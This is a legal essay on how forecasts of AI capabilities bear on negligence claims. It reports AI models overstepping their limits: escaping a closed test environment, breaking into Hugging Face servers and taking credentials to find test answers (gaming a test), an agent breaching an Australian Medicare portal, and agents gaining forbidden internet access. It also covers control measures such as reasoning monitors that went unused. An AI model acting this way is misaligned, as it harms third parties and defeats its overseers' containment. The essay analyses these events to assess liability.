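In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

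| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Researchers who count a model's wrong tokens may see steady improvement that looks sudden when they mark whole answers instead. A rise of only 19 percentage points in accuracy on each token can take the model from getting one answer in ten right to getting nine in ten right.

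Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent, but real models behaved much as the formula predicts. The researchers had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they marked the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two marking rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's top choice among several options is correct.

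A second cause is that the tests are too small. If a model gets half its tokens right, it gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. It will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and the researcher will conclude that the ability is absent. With 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra questions for the two arithmetic tasks and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

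To see what this means in court, suppose that breaking into the cold-storage firm takes ten steps and that one mistake ends the attempt. The company's previous model completed each step 80% of the time and the new one completes it 95% of the time, so the chance of a complete break-in has risen from 11% to 60%. The rise would seem sudden to a company that recorded only complete break-ins, but one that recorded how far each attempt got would have seen the model improving and could have worked out how the next improvement would change that chance.

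"It was emergent" is therefore a weak excuse when finer scoring would have revealed the trend. The precaution also takes little effort, because the company already has the model's outputs and only has to score them again. That makes B, the burden of precaution in the Hand formula, very small. The Fifth Circuit's requirement in *Borel* that manufacturers test in proportion to the danger supports the same conclusion.

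The defendant can fairly reply that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks that other researchers had already singled out. Before a release, a developer has to think of the dangerous task and then choose a measure on which performance will turn out to improve smoothly. A plaintiff's expert who does both after the injury has the benefit of hindsight, which courts try to exclude. This reply is much stronger for an unheard-of kind of harm than for hacking, which developers already test for.

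### Jumps that remain under finer marking

Wei and colleagues had considered the marking explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answer even while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict the size at which scores would rise sharply. Wei later wrote in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the "mirage" arguments did not convincingly debunk emergence.

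Some later experiments support that view. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested saved copies of models from different points in training on two large multiple-choice exams. They scored the answers in the usual way and by two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Performance jumped on all three measures once training error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, in much smaller models. The suddenness of emergence is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

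A developer could therefore run the finer tests in good faith and still be surprised. It would then have a reasonable state-of-the-art defence if it could show the jury what it had measured, but not if it argued only that models are generally unpredictable.

The result from Du and colleagues also makes it harder for later developers to use the defence that nobody could have known. Companies can forecast training error, so if an ability appeared in earlier models at a known level of error, the developer of a later model can estimate when its own model will reach that level. The comparison works only if both developers measure error on the same text. The first company to cross the threshold has no earlier model on which to base such an estimate.

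### Predicting an ability before it appears

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast an ability from models that still scored at or near chance. They fine-tuned these models, which means training them further on examples of one task. A model that guesses at random on an ordinary test may do better than chance after fine-tuning, and with more examples, the ability can appear in weaker models.

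They fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted the curve

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

Here E is the training error at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted numbers. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to get a prediction for models without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

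On MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, the method worked with models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on school mathematics problems, 2.3 on grammar judgements and 1.9 on common-sense questions. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this falls far short of OpenAI's factor of 1,000, but OpenAI's method required small models that could already solve the problems. Together, the two results roughly suggest that a developer can foresee an ability a long way ahead if its models have begun to show it, but only a little way ahead if they haven't.

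A factor of four may still be useful in a lawsuit. Snell and colleagues worked from copies saved during training, so a developer could probably apply the method a quarter of the way through its training run, before it had spent most of the money and well before release. Fine-tuning costs little compared with training a frontier model. If a company used the method to test for hacking ability and the ability showed up early, it would have something close to actual knowledge.

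They also tried a harder case, a coding benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but no such model existed to test the prediction.

The same paper reports that the jumps on MMLU and the common-sense test remained under continuous scoring. It adds that in many practical settings the outcome people care about may be all-or-nothing. Injuries are normally like this. The intruder either gets control of the refrigeration or doesn't, and the firm loses nothing from an attempt that fails at step nine. The harm can still happen all at once, even though smooth measures help the company anticipate the danger.

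### How often forecasts of test scores hold up

Most abilities fall somewhere between being wholly absent and improving along a reliably smooth curve. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied why scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. They measured how closely the result on each question followed the amount of computation, across five families of models and twelve benchmarks.

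For about 90% of the questions in a school science set, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with computation above 0.75. Comparing the correct answer with the other options, as a multiple-choice test does, reduced that share to 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Wrong options make multiple-choice scores hard to forecast. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 15%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 40% and the wrong one 45%, so it answers incorrectly even though the probability of the correct option has doubled. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too.

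Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend. Small changes in an experiment could change the trend. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one research group's experiment but rose and fell in another's, partly because the groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices.

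A developer's expert witness would quote the 39% to argue that the March prediction was too unreliable to act on, especially if the company had never checked its method on similar tests. But the tasks were ordinary academic benchmarks, and the figure may be higher or lower for hacking. The argument also works against a company that relied on a reassuring forecast. If capability forecasts fail this often, a prediction that the next model won't be able to break into networks doesn't justify skipping the test.

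Research from 2026 has improved the methods but has not settled the matter. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to do without fixed formulas, but still describes reliable prediction of test scores as a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments but frequently departs from it under realistic conditions. One reason is post-training, the further training done after the main run, which can make models with similar amounts of computation perform very differently. So a company that changed its model's post-training after forecasting the model's abilities could not safely rely on that forecast.

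### METR's time horizons

Another approach tracks the difficulty of the work AI systems can do, rather than their results on individual tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the best-known version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, and the system is often several times faster.

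According to a review of METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. METR puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours at the end of that year.

The models then became too capable for the tasks to measure well. In January 2026, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the larger set "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

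A similar problem affects tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks. To get even a rough estimate, the evaluators added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed the model would score zero on them.

Forecasts from these trends have tended to be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee says that their software engineering predictions for 2026, published on 14 January, seemed much too conservative by the following month. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

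The pace matters to a jury because it changes when a developer should expect the ability to arrive. Suppose a model has a horizon of five hours and an intrusion like the one at the cold-storage firm would take a human expert 40 hours. The horizon has to double three times, which takes 21 months at seven months per doubling, or about 11 months if it grows tenfold a year. A developer using either figure would foresee the ability, but one using the slower figure might honestly think that the next two releases were safe. If the faster figure was public by then, the plaintiff would argue that a reasonable developer should have used it.

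Time horizons are an imperfect guide to real work. METR's tasks are tidier, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and its human testers know less about the job than an employee would. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different results. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would not help a criminal with the tasks where the model always fails. The horizon is good evidence that models in general are becoming able to do longer and harder jobs, including hacking, but much weaker evidence of what a particular model could do to a particular victim.

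### Failures too rare to show up in tests

Besides what a model can do, a developer may want to know how often it will do something it normally refuses or avoids, such as helping a user make a poison. These failures can be so rare that ordinary tests will not find them.

Suppose a model fails in this way once in every 10 million queries. A company that runs 10,000 tests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. If the public then sends the model a billion queries a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. The company would have needed about 30 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure beforehand.

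A clean test result also doesn't rule out many failures in use. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, that could still mean up to about 300,000 failures daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic. A model may refuse a request on nearly every attempt and comply once in a thousand, so instead of recording one answer to each query, they estimated the probability p that the query would produce the bad behaviour. They converted it into a score,

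ψ = −log(−log p)

and found that for the riskiest queries the scores tend to fall on a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

In this formula, 1/n is the share of queries with at least a given risk score, so n = 1,000 refers to the riskiest query in a thousand. The researchers fitted a and b to the ten riskiest queries in their test, then extended the line to estimate the score of the riskiest query in 10,000 or 90,000.

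Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. Their method underestimated the risk of the single riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast how often different instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, again with fairly small errors.

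A forecast with a margin of error as wide as a factor of ten is often still precise enough for the Hand formula. Suppose that the model that fails 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year, causes an injury in one of every 1,000 failures, and that the average injury costs $100,000. The expected loss is $3.65 million a year, and if a filter that costs $300,000 a year would prevent most of it, leaving the filter out is a breach. Even if the company's forecast of the failure rate had been ten times too low, the expected loss would have come to $365,000, which is still more than the cost of the filter. Every developer knows roughly how many queries it handles, so it can calculate when a failure rate as low as one in 10 million would still cause many failures.

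Under Choi's standard, few companies would yet be careless merely for not using such a new technique. But the multiplication requires no new science, and a company that relied on 10,000 tests without a failure for a product with a billion daily queries would struggle to explain why it had not done the calculation.

Either a plaintiff or a defendant could point to the method's limits. The researchers tested it on at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 10,000 tests to a billion queries is a 100,000-fold increase. They also assumed that the public would send the same mix of queries as the testers. Real users change their behaviour, and those who want something dangerous will keep rewording a request until it works. For harm from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, a company can draw its test queries from past conversations, and the forecast may be accurate. For the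 cold-storage intruder, the forecast would probably be too low, and a developer that knows this has a reason to add a safety margin.

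## Developers' published warnings about their next models

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's training error and coding scores, neither of which describes an injury. Since 2025 the company has also published forecasts of dangerous abilities. In 2026 its models broke into other organisations' computers, so the warnings can now be compared with what followed.

### The biology warning

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its upcoming models would reach "High" capability in biology. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until the company was confident it had reduced the risks enough.

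Four weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse websites and do tasks on a virtual computer, and treated it as High. In its safety report, OpenAI called this a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for High.

OpenAI both made the forecast and decided whether its own model had fulfilled it, so the forecast came true only in a limited sense. Still, the definition of High specifies a kind of harm and a kind of user, so it would help someone injured by a poison made with a model's advice far more than a forecast of coding scores would. OpenAI wrote that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make such weapons, and could not definitively predict real-world misuse. It had forecast the ability but had not estimated the chance that anyone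 would use it. The probability of harm in the Hand formula depends on that chance.

OpenAI's statements about precautions might cause it more trouble in court than its forecast. The company called it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong safeguards should be. One of its executives said "near perfection" was needed, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). If OpenAI later released a model whose filter let dangerous material through, a plaintiff's lawyer would read both remarks to the jury. OpenAI could fairly answer that the law requires reasonable care, which is less than perfection, and that a company may set itself a higher standard without being liable whenever it falls short.

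### The cyber warning

OpenAI's warning of 10 December 2025, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, included scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to keep improving, and wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity.

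A model is High in cybersecurity if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's warning is the nearest real equivalent to the March prediction in the cold-storage example and describes the type of harm almost as clearly, but it is more hedged. Coulton (2025), reporting for Bloomberg, described it as an assumption that OpenAI was making about its new models.

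The December forecast was right, and within eight months it looked conservative. By August 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, as High. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its upcoming model Astra. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

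### The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI staff had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on public models, to research medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI reviewed past runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

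Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and called it "unacceptable". He ordered an urgent review that would also consider a police referral. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that there was no evidence the agent had reached personal information. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached!* that the incident might have affected three other government systems. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A negligence claim over the portal would probably be worth little, since the only known losses are the costs of investigating and repairing it.

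The July incident did more damage. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure the most they could do. The most active was an internal research model that the company never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

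OpenAI's models gained access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for internal systems. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first announcement that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible, reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

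For a negligence claim, the weeks before the intrusion matter most. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent getting forbidden access to the internet and exchanging messages with other agents. On 4 July agents caused an outage in an internal system, and the next day the company opened a security incident. Its security staff closed the gaps they had found, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know how significant the May observations were. OpenAI was already using automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests.

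OpenAI did not learn of the June breach in Australia until August, so the breach could not have influenced the decision to resume testing in July. A plaintiff could argue only that a company monitoring its agents properly would have known sooner.

### The UK institute's network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

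On 1 December the institute published results for a much harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a customer could get them to do.

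GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but it was one of the models in the Hugging Face incident in July, in which the internal research model did most of the damage. The models worked as a large group with an unusual amount of computation, and the company's weaknesses differed from those of the test network. A developer would have been wrong to treat a failed network test as proof that its model could not break into a real company.

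Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Specialists who test these models had underestimated them, so a developer has some excuse for having done the same before December 2026, but much less for models released afterwards.

Public warnings can also count against victims. After the December results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Most US states reduce a plaintiff's damages if its own carelessness contributed to the loss, so a company that ignored such advice and left an old flaw unpatched might recover only part of its losses from an AI developer.

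### Forecasts in securities filings

An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Suppose a frontier developer states in its S-1 that AI is about to speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, and bases this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

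A false statement in a registration statement is legally much riskier than one in a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the document contained a false statement that mattered to investors, or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone, or even that it was careless. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

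Investors who sue over a blog post usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, a general anti-fraud rule, and prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Congress also protects many forecasts by listed companies from private suits if the forecasts come with meaningful cautions, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion and so misled a reasonable investor. A company therefore needs real grounds for any expectation it states about its future models, though a forecast in an S-1 registration statement is not unlawful merely because it turns out to be wrong.

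The cold-storage firm bought no shares, so it has no claim under securities law. It could still use a filing as evidence, because courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it. Jurors would probably take the filing more seriously than a blog post, knowing that directors had risked their own money on its accuracy. But a defence lawyer would point out that companies have a reason to exaggerate dangers in these documents, since investors sue over omitted risks much more often than over listed ones.

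A statement about faster research would also be limited evidence of foreseeability, because it describes no particular injury. It would mainly affect when a developer should expect a dangerous ability. If progress is twice as fast, a developer that expected the ability in a year should expect it in about six months, and should bring its tests and safeguards forward.

If a company scheduled its precautions by its own estimate of the pace of progress, and an outside evaluator with access to its data found a faster pace, the company would have to explain the difference. A plaintiff could seek the underlying data in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant internal documents, although a judge might order the plaintiff to keep it confidential.

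### The Hugging Face incident as a negligence claim

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported in August. A suit under the federal computer-crime statute would be difficult because the statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as lawyers point out in Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*. Negligence is the more natural claim. Hugging Face could bring that claim in California and offer the December 2025 warning as evidence.

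Hugging Face would have little trouble proving factual cause, but only because OpenAI came forward. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and still could not tell which model was attacking it. If a developer were less candid, a victim might never find out whom to sue.

To decide whether OpenAI owed a duty of care, a California judge would consider a category of conduct, such as testing models for hacking ability on computers with some route to the internet. Careless tests of this kind clearly put outsiders at risk. The claim is simpler than the cold-storage firm's because OpenAI was running the models itself, with no criminal customer involved. The December warning would support finding a duty, but the judge could probably find one without it.

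Hugging Face might also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by promising safeguards. In most states, someone who undertakes to protect others can owe them a duty to do it carefully, for instance if those people relied on the promise. Reliance would be hard to prove here, since Hugging Face would have to show, for example, that it relaxed its own security because of OpenAI's blog post.

The kind of loss Hugging Face suffered is a more serious obstacle to its claim. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Hugging Face would argue that the intruders had damaged its computers, while OpenAI would call the bills purely financial loss, which courts often refuse to compensate in negligence. The claim could fail on this point even if OpenAI had clearly foreseen the intrusion.

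On the question of breach, OpenAI could more easily defend reducing the models' refusals than leaving out the monitors. A test of a model's maximum capabilities would not work if the model kept refusing. The monitors, however, would have read the models' reasoning without changing the test's difficulty, and OpenAI already used them elsewhere.

We can use invented figures to illustrate how much the December warning would add. Suppose that the intrusion costs Hugging Face $5 million (L), and that running the monitors on the tests would have cost $50,000 (B) and prevented the intrusion. Failing to run them is then a breach if P is above 1%. P is the chance that the models can break into a defended company, multiplied by the chance that, if they can, they will do so during the tests.

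| What the developer had reason to take into account | Able to break in | Would do so during the tests | P | P × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the warning nor the events of May to July | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| The December warning only | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% | $20,000 |
| The events of May to July only | 20% | 10% | 2% | $100,000 |
| Both | 80% | 10% | 8% | $400,000 |

On these figures, the developer would not have had to use the monitors on the basis of the December warning alone. It would have had to use them after seeing the agents' behaviour between May and July, with or without the warning, because that behaviour was evidence that models under test might leave the test environment. The warning matters more for expensive precautions. If better isolation would have delayed the tests at a cost of $200,000, a reasonable developer would have had to accept the delay only if it had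 both the warning and the evidence from the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI could reply that the people who restarted the tests did not understand what the other team had seen in May. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their duties as known to the company, so the argument would probably not help the company much on breach. It might help against punitive damages, which juries award on top of compensation for outrageous conduct such as ignoring a known serious risk. In California, a jury can award them against a company only if it finds that an officer, director or managing agent had the necessary state of mind.

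OpenAI's post-mortem would be awkward evidence. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", and estimated that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the estimate was for the system in use in August, and OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitors it used to review the incident. Hugging Face would have to show that the system available in early July would also have caught the problem. OpenAI also wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", early signals should have prompted a faster response, but a jury is supposed to disregard hindsight.

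OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests like these, but Hugging Face could not use that to prove negligence. Federal courts and most state courts exclude evidence of later safety improvements for that purpose, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Courts are often more willing to admit a company's analysis of what went wrong.

The December warning would help Hugging Face most on proximate cause. OpenAI would argue that it had warned about people misusing its models, but that here the models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, without any human instructing them to attack it. Hugging Face would answer that this was only the manner of the harm, like the rat in *United Novelty*. The type of harm was an intrusion into a company's network, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's definition of High.

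OpenAI would also point out that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. That would normally be a strong argument, but OpenAI had predicted models that could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and then relied on software with such a flaw to contain them. A jury could reasonably conclude that this kind of escape was the risk that made the tests dangerous.

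Hugging Face would probably win on proximate cause but might not recover all its damages. The models got in partly through exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, so a jury could assign it a share of the fault.

### If the warning had been different

If OpenAI had published no warning, Hugging Face would lose a convenient description of the harm in OpenAI's own words. It could still point to the events of May to July, and it could argue that a company does not run a difficult hacking test on a model unless it thinks the model may be able to hack. The 20% in the table is therefore probably too low. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, an article in Tech Policy Press, uses the incident to argue for strict liability, under which Hugging Face would not have to prove breach and the absence of a warning would matter much less.

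Outsiders also gave warnings. If they had been the only ones to do so, the claim would depend more on what OpenAI should have known. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the seven months from December to July, task length would increase by a factor of about 1.8 at the slower rate and about 2.8 at the faster one. Newer models then exceeded even the faster projection.

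*Trimarco* suggests that published warnings from safety bodies can be enough to send a case to a jury. A frontier developer could hardly claim not to know of the institute that tests its models. *Hooper* shows that a forecast may require precautions even if it understates the danger. But AISI's projections concern frontier models in general, so OpenAI could argue that they gave no particular reason to worry about one research model in one test environment. Without the May and July events, that argument might succeed.

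A warning that predicted only higher benchmark scores would be the least useful of the three. Suppose OpenAI had published the rise from 27% to 76% and predicted further gains, without mentioning intrusions or the High level. The score could rise by at most another 24 points, so the test had little room left to show further improvement. The challenges are also artificial exercises, and Hugging Face would need an expert to explain what success on them implies for a real company's servers.

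Even so, such a steep rise over three months would be a reason to investigate. The duty to test in *Borel* would require a developer that saw the rise to find out what its models could do to real systems, and OpenAI's July tests were an attempt to do this. Hugging Face would have to accept that testing was reasonable and focus on how OpenAI ran the tests.

### The developer's answers

OpenAI's best argument about the December statement is that it was a planning assumption. A company can prepare for the worst without admitting that the worst is likely. Courts have good reason to respect that distinction, because otherwise the most cautious developers would create the most evidence against themselves.

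The argument works better against demands for expensive precautions than against demands for cheap ones. In the example above, once the events of May to July have raised the second number to 10%, the $50,000 monitoring is required if the chance that the models are able to break in is above 10%, and the $200,000 delay only if that chance is above 40%. A statement that the models "could" reach High might justify the monitoring but leave real doubt about the delay.

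The warnings were also vague. In December, OpenAI did not say which model would reach High, when, or how likely that was, and it wrote mainly about attackers misusing its products. A plaintiff with an unusual injury would find little in the statement that described it. Hugging Face's injury, however, fits the definition well. Its disclosure said the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". That helps to show that the harm was foreseeable, but it also raises the question of why Hugging Face was not better prepared.

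Both warnings contain some promotion. Near the end of the biology statement, OpenAI predicted that safety and security would become sectors that "pencil out for investors" and promised to help speed this up. In the cyber statement, it described Aardvark, its own tool for finding security flaws. Jurors may discount a forecast that also advertises the company's work. But OpenAI would want them to believe what the same documents say about its safeguards, so it would struggle to argue that the warnings were salesmanship.

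A developer that warned and then prepared has a much better defence. The law firm Hogan Lovells says that risk assessments, testing and monitoring records may all be critical when a court considers foreseeability. A company can also use these records to show that it took reasonable steps. In December OpenAI listed precautions that included training models to refuse clear abuse, monitoring customers' activity, hiring experts to attack its defences and planning special access for vetted defenders. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. If a customer had misused a released model despite these precautions, OpenAI could plausibly say that it had foreseen the danger and taken reasonable care.

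That record would help OpenAI less against Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in public use. Some of those protections would have interfered with the tests, but the monitoring would not have. In *United Novelty*, the employer's rule against gasoline became evidence against the employer because it had not enforced the rule in its own workshop. Hugging Face could make the same argument about monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere but not in the tests that went wrong.

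## The ChatGPT and Character.AI lawsuits

Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have sued the companies behind ChatGPT and Character.AI. In most of these cases, the immediate cause of death was the victim's own act or another person's crime, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for either. The companies therefore argue that they could not have foreseen the deaths.

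### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide ten months later, in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

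In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims (*Order*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the order contains no findings about what the defendants knew.

The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty of care. In Florida, people are not normally liable for failing to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia's lawyers conceded that nobody at the company had physical control over Setzer, but argued that its control over the app should count instead. Conway noted that they cited no authority for this.

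Conway accepted their other argument, which relies on *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), where the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". She found Garcia's complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the app's risks. By releasing the app, she wrote, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

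Some of the allegations she cited concern Google, where both founders used to work. According to the complaint, they wanted to release a chatbot there in 2021, and Google refused on safety and fairness grounds. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. This early risk forecast predated the company Garcia was suing. On this reasoning, warnings raised at the founders' previous employer still count toward what harm was foreseeable at their new company.

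A warning that people may read too much into a chatbot's replies is less specific than a prediction of suicide. It was enough for duty because Florida judges consider foreseeability only in general terms at that stage. At trial, Garcia would also have had to prove proximate cause, and under *McCain* the jury would then have considered the specific injury.

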